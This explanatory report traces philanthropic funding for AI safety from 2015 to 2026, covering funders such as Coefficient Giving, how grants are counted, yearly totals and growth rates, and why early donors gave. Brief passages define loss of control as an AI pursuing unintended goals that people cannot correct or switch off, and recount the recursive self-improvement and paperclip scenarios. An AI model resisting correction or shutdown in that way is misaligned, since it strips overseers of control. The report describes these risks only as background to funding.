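# The growth of philanthropic funding for AI safety since 2015, and what drove it

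## What counts as AI safety funding, and who provides it?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. Philanthropy has paid for much of it. Donors gave the field a few million dollars in 2015 and expect to commit well over $1 billion in 2026. AI companies, governments and universities also pay for such work.

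Loss of control would mean that an AI system acting on its own pursues goals its developers never intended, and that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Misuse means that a person uses a capable model to cause harm, such as by designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the web page for Coefficient Giving's AI fund, also lists accidents and drastic social change as dangers. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest grantmaker. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The likelihood of these dangers is disputed. Open Philanthropy's guidance to applicants said that AI could cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years, but acknowledged that scientists still debate the nature and extent of the risks.

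Much of the money goes to technical research. This includes work on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), understanding what happens inside a model (interpretability), and limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do (control). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped found the study of control. It also describes grantmakers urging organisations to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for talent. Grants can also be very small. In a 2025 call for proposals across 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy offered support ranging from credits for using commercial models to seed money for a new organisation.

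Donors also pay for policy work, such as drafting rules for AI developers or working out how countries could verify an agreement, and for training programmes that bring new people into the field. They fund model testing too. According to a fundraising appeal by Manifund (2026), a platform for small and fast grants, a $190,000 grant in January 2024 paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Researchers now use the questions to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model.

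### Narrow and broad scope

In the narrow sense, AI safety funding covers only work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The broad sense also includes work on fairness, privacy, jobs, child safety and other areas where AI already causes harm or may soon do so. Both boundaries are vague, and funders draw them in different places.

The funding of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, can be hard to classify. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders, reports that the foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, and the effects of AI on young people. Only some of that work would count as AI safety under a narrow definition. The foundation also gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits for community services, the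 arts and local journalism, as it announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026). Those grants are philanthropy about AI, but they hardly belong in a total for AI safety, whether narrow or broad.

Coefficient Giving also funds borderline work. It set aside $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's notice to its researchers, *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Some of that work concerns risks, but mostly not catastrophic ones. Biosecurity is even harder to classify, because a pathogen designed with AI's help is one of the misuse scenarios that worry safety funders most. Coefficient reports its biosecurity grants separately from its AI grants, while the OpenAI Foundation includes biological defence in its AI programme, so their AI totals are not comparable without adjustment.

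### The four sources

Private donors and foundations are the source of AI safety funding with the best public records. AI companies also pay for their own safety teams and give outsiders grants, model access and computing time. Governments provide funding through research agencies and through AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In the United States, for example, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

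Universities are the fourth source, and the hardest to measure. They pay professors, house laboratories and support doctoral students, but rarely record how much of this spending goes to AI safety. Foundations and governments also fund many of their projects, so adding a laboratory's whole budget to its funders' grants would count some money twice.

Public, corporate and charitable funding for AI safety is often mixed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Manifund found no published breakdown by backer, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much came from each type of source.

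Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder of AI safety, which is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where part-time evaluators recommend grants. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, and refuses gifts from the major AI companies and their employees.

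Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research and treats safety as one part of a wider AI programme. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund uses money from several donors to fill urgent gaps quickly. Individuals and new projects can get funding from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking in 2026, and from the Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone Commons, also new in 2026, lets several donors share one panel of evaluators.

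### Effective altruism and its test

Many of the early donors came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where giving does the most good. Its followers compare causes as well as charities, asking whether a dollar does more against malaria, factory farming or some future catastrophe. They try not to favour a cause just because it is close to home.

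A common tool for such comparisons, and one that Open Philanthropy used in choosing its causes, is the test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the scale of the problem, neglectedness is how little others already spend on it, and tractability is how far extra effort would help. One version turns the test into a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

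The three factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the units cancel to leave good per dollar. Neglectedness explains much of the early appeal of AI safety. An extra $1 million increases the resources of a field that spends $5 million a year by 20 per cent, but those of a field that spends $1 billion a year by only 0.1 per cent. By this reasoning, a field becomes less attractive to donors as its funding grows, unless they come to see the problem as larger, nearer or easier to work on.

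The arithmetic is much less exact for AI than it looks, because nobody can count AI catastrophes averted the way a malaria charity can count deaths among people who did and did not receive bed nets. The first two factors therefore rest on judgement, and people who accept the same formula can reach very different answers.

### From donor to researcher

In the simplest case, a donor gives to a research organisation, which pays a researcher. Often there are more steps. For example, Coefficient's staff investigate applicants for money from Moskovitz and Tuna and decide which grants to back. A grant now typically needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. BlueDot Impact obtained $25.6 million over three years this way in 2025. BlueDot in turn makes grants of up to $200,000 to people who leave other careers to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. A recipient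 might use the money to pay rent while learning to do interpretability research.

The last part of that route is regranting, in which a funder gives money to another funder, or to an individual, who chooses the final recipients. In Manifund's programme, donors supply the budgets and "regrantors", often researchers with day jobs, decide where the money goes. In 2025, thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million. In August 2023, four regrantors had given the research group Timaeus $143,000 in initial funding. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment organisation to which Coefficient has granted $160 million. Manifund uses such cases to argue that part-time grantmakers notice people whom a foundation's staff would miss. This is plausible, but Manifund chose its examples after seeing which grants had done well, and it was raising money for the programme at the time.

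Some donors first give to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. US law sets no deadline for paying out the money, so a gift can count as charity in one year and reach a researcher many years later.

When money passes through several organizations, the same dollar can be counted more than once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research nonprofit secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, from supporters including Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. But Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn had also paid into the AI Safety Fund, as had Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *AI Safety Fund*, a page by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that manages the fund. A dollar from Schmidt Sciences could therefore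 appear in its own accounts, in the fund's grants and in FAR.AI's receipts. A careful tally counts it once, either when it leaves the original donor or when it reaches the final recipient. Manifund acknowledges some double counting in its own table of funders but thinks it is too small to change the overall picture.

### Announced, committed, paid and spent

A funder announces money when it makes its plans public, commits money when it approves or signs a grant, and pays when the cash leaves its account. The recipient may spend the cash months or years later. At any given time, the amounts announced, committed and paid can differ widely. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a $1 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation for all its programmes, not only safety. By late September, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according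 to Manifund, citing Inside Philanthropy.

Annual totals can differ depending on whether they count grants when they are signed, announced, paid or spent. In a hypothetical example, a foundation signs an agreement in December 2025 to give a laboratory $6 million for work from 2026 to 2028. It pays $1 million on signing, $3 million in 2026 and $2 million in 2027, and announces the grant in February 2026. The laboratory needs time to hire, so its spending starts slowly.

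| Counting rule ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of announcement | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Year of commitment | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year of payment | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over the term | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year the laboratory spends it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every row adds up to $6 million, but between 2025 and 2026 the foundation's giving falls to zero measured by commitments and triples measured by payments. It is therefore misleading to add one funder's figure from the second row to another's from the third, or to compare a year of commitments with a year of spending.

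Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Counting by commitment puts the whole sum in a single year, while spreading it over the term gives about $23 million a year. Coefficient states its headline totals as commitments, which show what it has decided to fund but overstate the work funded in a given year when multi-year grants are growing. The counting method matters less for short grants. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two twelve-month grants for meetings of scientists on AI risk, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, so the method can shift the money by a year at most.

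American tax returns allow a partial check. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, where one column follows the foundation's own books and another lists its charitable disbursements. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require cash accounting for the second column, whatever method the foundation uses elsewhere. If a foundation approves $50,000 in grants but pays $30,000 within the year, the first column can show $50,000 while the second shows $30,000, according to *Understanding Form 990-PF*, a guide by the tax-software firm Tax990.

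Grants also differ from investments. A grant buys no ownership, and the funder does not expect the money back. An investment buys a share in a company and may return a profit, which the funder can give away again, so adding the two together overstates what the funder has given up. Since October 2026, Coefficient's stated policy has been that it and Good Ventures will by default donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. An investment in a start-up working on AI risk could therefore be counted in the funding totals for both AI safety and malaria.

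Some support is not cash. The US tax authority, the IRS, includes non-cash help in its definition of grants and other assistance, and in AI safety that help is often computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. The researchers may well need the computing time more than the money, but Nvidia was valuing its own product, and providing it may cost the company much less than $250 million.

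## How much has been given each year, and how reliable are the figures?

AI safety funding rose from an estimated $1.75 million in 2014 to somewhere between $110 million and $220 million in 2024. Nobody has measured the whole period with one method. The early figures are estimates of what organisations spent, while most of the later ones are totals of what funders promised. The projected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, but many of the amounts in it are plans or guesses.

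The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grant database to estimate how much the effective altruism movement spent on AI safety. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range for 2020 in his book *The Precipice*. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are totals of the grants that funders list publicly, and those for 2025 and 2026 are totals of the rows in Manifund's funder bulletin.

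| Year | $ million | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending on existential risk from AI |
| 2015 | 3.28 | Centre for Effective Altruism | The same, with some company researchers |
| 2016 | 6.56 | Centre for Effective Altruism | The same |
| 2017 | 10.5 | Centre for Effective Altruism | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | about 40 | 80,000 Hours | Spending by the effective altruism movement |
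| 2020 | 10–50 | Toby Ord | Spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2023 | about 80 | Public grant lists | Three large grantmakers only |
| 2024 | 111.2 | Public grant lists | Grants from foundations, companies and one US agency |
| 2024 | 215.6 | Public grant lists, adjusted | The same, with Open Philanthropy's own total |
| 2025 | about 566 | Manifund | Giving by the funders in the bulletin |
| 2026 | about 1,852 | Manifund | Expected giving by a longer list of funders |

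### The estimate for 2014 to 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did nearly all of this work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme. If only part of an organisation's work concerned AI safety, the centre counted a share of its budget based on its mix of projects. It left out near-term AI policy work and computer scientists who studied subjects such as verification or transparency for other reasons.

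The centre tried to count money in the year the work took place. This made a large difference for the 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The centre assumed that the recipients spent none of the money in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. The schedule came from aggregate data, so it may be wrong for any particular grant.

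Company researchers were harder to count. The centre asked some of them, and some people outside the companies, how much of their time went on safety. It then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. It called both the time estimates and the cost figure very rough. It estimated that at the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 each. Four to seven researchers at $300,000 would cost $1.2–2.1 million a year. The cost for 2016 itself was lower, because most of DeepMind's team joined near the end of the year. Even so, a different assumption about the cost per researcher would have noticeably changed the field's $6.56 million total.

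Part of the growth is hard to interpret because several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in this period. By the Centre for Effective Altruism's guess, someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would have cost about ten times as much after the move. Measured funding would therefore jump even if the person kept doing the same research.

The $10.5 million figure for 2017 is less reliable than the other three. The centre guessed how fast research groups could expand instead of asking them, and it left out a planned centre under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the next round of Future of Life Institute grants.

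### Grant lists from 2018 to 2024

Estimates for the years after 2017 are based on grants rather than budgets. Open Philanthropy and several other funders publish their grants, so anyone can add up those for AI safety. Doing so gives about $46 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The last figure is based on the assumption that two thirds of the fund's $6.67 million in grants concerned AI.

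Giving on these lists rose by an average of about $13 million a year, but very unevenly. Open Philanthropy often made large grants lasting several years, such as $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, and the lists count the whole amount in the first year. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund promised about $32 million to AI safety. It then collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and some recipients may never have received their money. The totals also leave out a 2021 cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, worth $665 million when the institute received it. Counting it as AI safety funding in that year would raise the 2021 total above the 2025 total.

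The count for 2024 is the most detailed. It dates from January 2025 and covers AI safety only in the narrow sense.

| Funder or programme | AI safety grants in 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation safety programme | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
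| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **111.2** |

This total includes some money that is not philanthropic. The National Science Foundation is a government agency, OpenAI paid for its own grants, and companies and foundations both paid into the AI Safety Fund. Without those three rows, $88.3 million remains. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend over two years, so a little of Open Philanthropy's money may be counted twice. The total leaves out the AI companies' own safety teams, which cost perhaps $32 million a year at the time, and nearly all university spending.

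Some rows are also doubtful. The Future of Life Institute had not published a summary of its 2024 grants, so its $5 million is a guess based on the programmes it had announced. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row comes from a list of $19.86 million in grants for all purposes, but according to Manifund, the fund's own chart shows that it gave $41 million that year. If two thirds of the $41 million went to AI safety, the same share as on the list, the fund gave about $27 million to AI safety, twice the amount counted.

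### Why there are two figures for Open Philanthropy in 2024

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million in 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2024 figure is more than two and a half times the $63.6 million in the grant count.

Differences in scope probably explain much of the gap. Coefficient's total covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and fieldbuilding includes training programmes and career advice. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger (2025), who runs the organisation, put its 2024 commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million. That leaves about $118 million for security and fieldbuilding, if the later total counts technical research in the same way. Security probably received little of this, since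 Berger admitted that nobody at the organisation had clear responsibility for AI security in recent years and that it had been slow to hire for the subject. Fieldbuilding would then account for most of the $118 million, and a count of safety research could easily have missed it. Coefficient has not published a breakdown that would confirm this.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, grants usually appear in its database within a few months, sometimes later if the recipient wants to make its own announcement, and in rare cases never. Grants from the last months of 2024 may therefore have been missing in January 2025. The amount missing can be very large when giving speeds up. In autumn 2026 the database held about $287 million in grants for that year from the organisation's AI fund and its fund for wider work on catastrophic risk, although Coefficient had committed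 $352 million in August alone.

The effect of the delay on the 2024 figures is less clear. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco raised the Open Philanthropy figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for late and unpublished grants, and warned that this made them hard to compare with earlier years. Jacco made the correction after a reader commented that the database might be missing as much as half of the organisation's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. If half of its 2024 spending on AI safety had also been missing, the full amount would have been about $127 million, still $41 million less than the reported total.

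The database also leaves out most of the money given on the organisation's advice by donors other than Good Ventures. Berger estimated that these donors supplied about 15 per cent of all the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024. Fifteen per cent of $168 million would be $25 million. But the organisation also launched a $104 million fund against lead poisoning that year with several outside donors, so their share of the AI funding may have been much lower.

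Commitment dates could move some grants from one year to another. Manifund saw the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fall from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants. No similar evidence has emerged for 2024. Multi-year grants alone cannot explain the gap, because the grant count and Coefficient's total both assign a grant's full value to the year it was awarded.

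The two figures are therefore compatible. The $63.6 million is a minimum based on published grants, while the $168 million better measures what the organisation decided to spend on the field as it defined it. Neither includes all its work on AI. Berger also described a programme on AI governance and policy, which the wording of the $168 million total does not clearly cover.

Coefficient Giving reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. The $351 million for AI safety was about a third of that. The roughly $1 billion expected from Coefficient in 2026, by contrast, is for AI safety alone.

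### The funder bulletin for 2025 and 2026

Manifund publishes the only regularly updated table of the whole group of funders. The edition of 1 November 2026 gives these amounts:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from announced plans |
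| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in job advertisements, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Stated upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communication |
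| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projected from grants to date |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about 10 | Multi-year pledge divided by years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projected from grants to date |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left in its predecessor, plus fundraising |
| **Sum** | **about 566** | **about 1,852** | |

Coefficient supplies 72 per cent of the total for 2025 and 54 per cent for 2026. Its growth accounts for $591 million of the increase between the two years, or nearly half. The OpenAI Foundation, which made no safety grants in 2025, accounts for another $250 million. Manifund pointed out in the summer edition that the other large funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing public prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

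Even the 2025 figures depend on what is counted. The $409 million for Coefficient is the sum of two funds in its database, $324 million for AI and $85 million for wider work on catastrophic risk, some of which has little to do with AI. Coefficient's own total for 2025 is $351 million, and using it would lower the year's sum to about $508 million. The table also has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, although Astralis had raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. This omission makes giving in 2025 look smaller than it was and growth into 2026 look faster.

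The amounts for 2026 are much less certain. Manifund's figure for the OpenAI Foundation starts from a statement in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, with more to come. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its areas, including animal welfare. The figure for Astralis is a goal for money "mobilised", which may include donations it has raised but not yet granted.

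Several estimates changed greatly within a few months. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That summer, Manifund doubled the increase to forecast about $350 million for the year, but later replaced this figure with Longview's own target of $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $20–40 million in 2026, but a single round produced recommendations of about $63 million. Lightcone Commons' first round grew from about $20 million to $45 million. These changes partly cancelled out, and the later edition also added Astralis and the GTR fund, so the total stayed close to $1.8 billion. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund the money does not seem to have materialised.

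### How much of the sum is double counting?

Some money appears in two rows of the bulletin. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its grants through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026, so both funders' totals include that amount. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose remaining money is in its successor's row, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact receives much of its funding from Coefficient, so up to all of its $11 million may also be in Coefficient's row. Together these overlaps come to at most about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the 2026 sum.

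It is less certain whether Dustin Moskovitz's gifts are counted twice. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and might give up to $10 million to Lightcone Commons in its first year. If Coefficient's expected $1 billion already included those gifts, the overlap would reach about $55 million, or 3 per cent. Nothing in Coefficient's announcement suggests that it does. A donor can support several funds with different money, as Jaan Tallinn does with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, in which case nothing is counted twice.

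Longview could create a larger overlap, because money that a client gives to another fund in the table on Longview's advice would count in both rows. If every dollar of Longview's $200 million appeared elsewhere, the total overlap would be about 14 per cent. Even on that extreme assumption, about $1.6 billion would remain. Errors in the forecasts for Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation could easily be larger than this overlap.

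Adding the 2025 and 2026 columns together could also double-count some money, even though each column is correct for its own year. Coefficient's three-year grant to BlueDot counts in full in 2025, but BlueDot may pass part of it on as grants in 2026, and that part would be counted again.

Manifund has also tried to count individual grants across the field's whole history in a public database, *Trace*. At its launch in August 2026, the database covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of the increase may be older grants that Manifund had only just found, so it does not measure giving over those months. Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the database includes Manifund's own guesses for funders that report nothing. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities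 Fund, itemised grants make up only 9 per cent of a $47 million total. *Trace* is useful for finding who funded a particular organisation, but its yearly totals depend heavily on such guesses.

### How fast has funding grown?

The average annual growth rate between two years is:

annual growth = (final amount ÷ first amount)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

From $3.28 million in 2015 to $111.2 million in 2024, funding multiplied by about 34 in nine years, which works out at 48 per cent a year. Other endpoints give different rates:

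| First figure | Last figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014: $1.75m | 2024: $111.2m | 51% |
| 2015: $3.28m | 2024: $111.2m | 48% |
| 2016: $6.56m | 2024: $111.2m | 42% |
| 2015: $3.28m | 2024: $215.6m, with Open Philanthropy's own total | 59% |
| 2015: $3.28m | 2025: $566m | 67% |
| 2015: $3.28m | 2026: $1,852m, expected | 78% |

Over such a long period, even large errors have a modest effect on the annual growth rate. If the final amount is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly multiplier changes by a factor of 2^(1/9), or about 1.08, which is roughly the difference between 48 and 59 per cent growth a year.

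A more serious problem is that the 2015 and 2024 figures measure different things. The 2015 figure is spending in the year the work was done, and it includes company researchers. The 2024 figure is mostly grants in the year they were awarded, including money for later years, and it excludes the companies' own safety teams. Adding the estimated $32 million for those teams would raise the annual growth rate from 48 to 52 per cent. Counting grants the same way in both years would lower it by more. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, three times the field's estimated spending that year, but under the Centre for Effective Altruism's method the resulting grants added nothing to the 2015 total. Counting his gift in full, as a modern grant list would, raises the 2015 figure to about $13 million and cuts the growth rate to about 27 per cent. The long-run rate up to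 2024 could therefore be anywhere from about 25 to 60 per cent a year, depending on what is counted.

Mismatched sources distort growth rates far more for recent years, because the error is not spread over a long period. The combined giving of Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund grew by nearly 90 per cent in 2025, by their own figures and assuming Longview gave about $30 million in 2024. Comparing the $111.2 million for 2024 with Manifund's $566 million for 2025 wrongly suggests that funding grew fivefold. Coefficient's total roughly doubled, from $168 million to $351 million, and Longview reported more than doubling its giving to AI safety, to over $60 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total fell from $41 million to $35 million. The three funders' plans for 2026 imply a further rise of about 180 per cent. If Coefficient and Longview come close to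 their plans, growth will have accelerated, but by less than the field totals suggest.

### Compared with spending on AI itself

Funding for AI safety is still small compared with what companies spend on developing AI. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 125 times what the three large grantmakers with public grant lists gave to AI safety that year. Even the $1.85 billion that safety funders expect to give in 2026 is less than a fifth of that investment, and the whole industry now spends far more than $10 billion each year. The comparison is rough because an investment can pay for several years of work and OpenAI spends some of its money on its own safety research.

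## Who were the first donors, and what persuaded them?

Before 2015, the money for AI safety research came from a few wealthy individuals, many smaller donors, and some institutions that were mainly interested in other things. The field became much better known in January 2015, when Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million for a research programme. That December he helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit funded by donations.

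### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Two small organisations did nearly all the work on AI safety in 2014. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at about $1 million each. MIRI worked only on AI, while FHI studied the long-term future of humanity, including existential risks (threats to human survival).

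The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) owed its existence to James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, and that a small part of it paid for the institute. The school that Martin endowed supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016, or £2.5 million. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) attributes another 20 per cent to the insurer Amlin and the rest to private donors.

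Neither of the two largest funders had chosen AI safety as a cause. Martin believed this would be a "make or break century", with many connected dangers, and wanted somebody to study them together. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that relied on the same few catastrophe models might fail together. In its first years FHI worked largely on the ethics of using technology to enhance people's abilities, partly because the European Union was funding such research. AI became a major subject only around 2010, and the institute hired its first two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

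Institutional money came with conditions. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), FHI's manager said that the institute had 12 staff and a budget of about £700,000, of which more than 80 per cent came from two large projects. Both would end by April 2016, and no funding was guaranteed after that. Most researchers could largely follow their own priorities, but their funders still constrained them considerably. One job advertisement had attracted four candidates the institute wanted, but it could afford to hire only one.

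Each researcher cost the Future of Humanity Institute between £55,000 and £77,000 a year, so a single donor could make a visible difference. Alexander Tamas, for example, paid for the fellowship of Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk. Dewey and the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were the only two researchers said to be almost entirely free to work on what they thought most important.

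### Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn

MIRI relied much more on individuals. The self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was its first large backer. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched donations up to $100,000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 in gifts from his foundation, nearly all of which had arrived by 2018.

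Thiel may not have thought of his first gifts as safety funding in today's sense. The institute's official purpose at the time was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, so its donors were paying for an attempt to build the technology as well as to make it safe. Thiel's foundation has also concentrated on technologies he considers potential breakthroughs, a focus that fits building AI at least as well as making it safe.

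Tallinn's reasons are much better documented. He had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do when, in 2007, he came across an essay by Yudkowsky predicting that AI smarter than people would end human civilisation. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how he wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for such AI was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They talked for four hours in a California café, and afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

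An argument about recursive self-improvement convinced Tallinn. An AI that is good at designing AI could build a better version of itself, and each version could build a better one, until people could no longer switch it off. Tallinn said in 2018 that he still considered this possible, though he had come to take other scenarios seriously too. He compared judging an argument to debugging a program. He looked for a mistake, and if he found none, he gave the idea some weight. This helps explain why he backed people without academic credentials whom most philanthropists would have ignored.

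Tallinn gave small sums to groups that seemed promising and gradually increased them if the groups lasted and produced work. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Popular Science reports that he initially gave it close to $200,000, while Beckstead recorded £60,000 in seed money, roughly half as much. The larger figure may include later payments. By 2018 he had given MIRI more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000, and was spreading his money across 11 organisations with different approaches.

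Around 2017, Jaan Tallinn decided to give his money away faster. He thought the human economy would quite likely not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make any money he had saved worthless. He began giving through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which in 2019 provided about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Early donors found it easier to start organisations than to fund research. In April 2014, two years after its founding, CSER had not begun its research programmes. It had narrowly missed a large European Research Council grant, and its three founders all had other full-time jobs.

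### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom began a book on existential risks in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Its best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Such an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it might use the atoms in human bodies as raw material. Martin's school was FHI's largest funder for most of the time Bostrom was writing, so a gift for studying the century's problems in general helped produce the book that drew later donors to AI.

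Musk and Bill Gates praised the book. Ough reports that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The wording was broad enough that computer scientists could sign the letter without expecting machines to surpass people any time soon.

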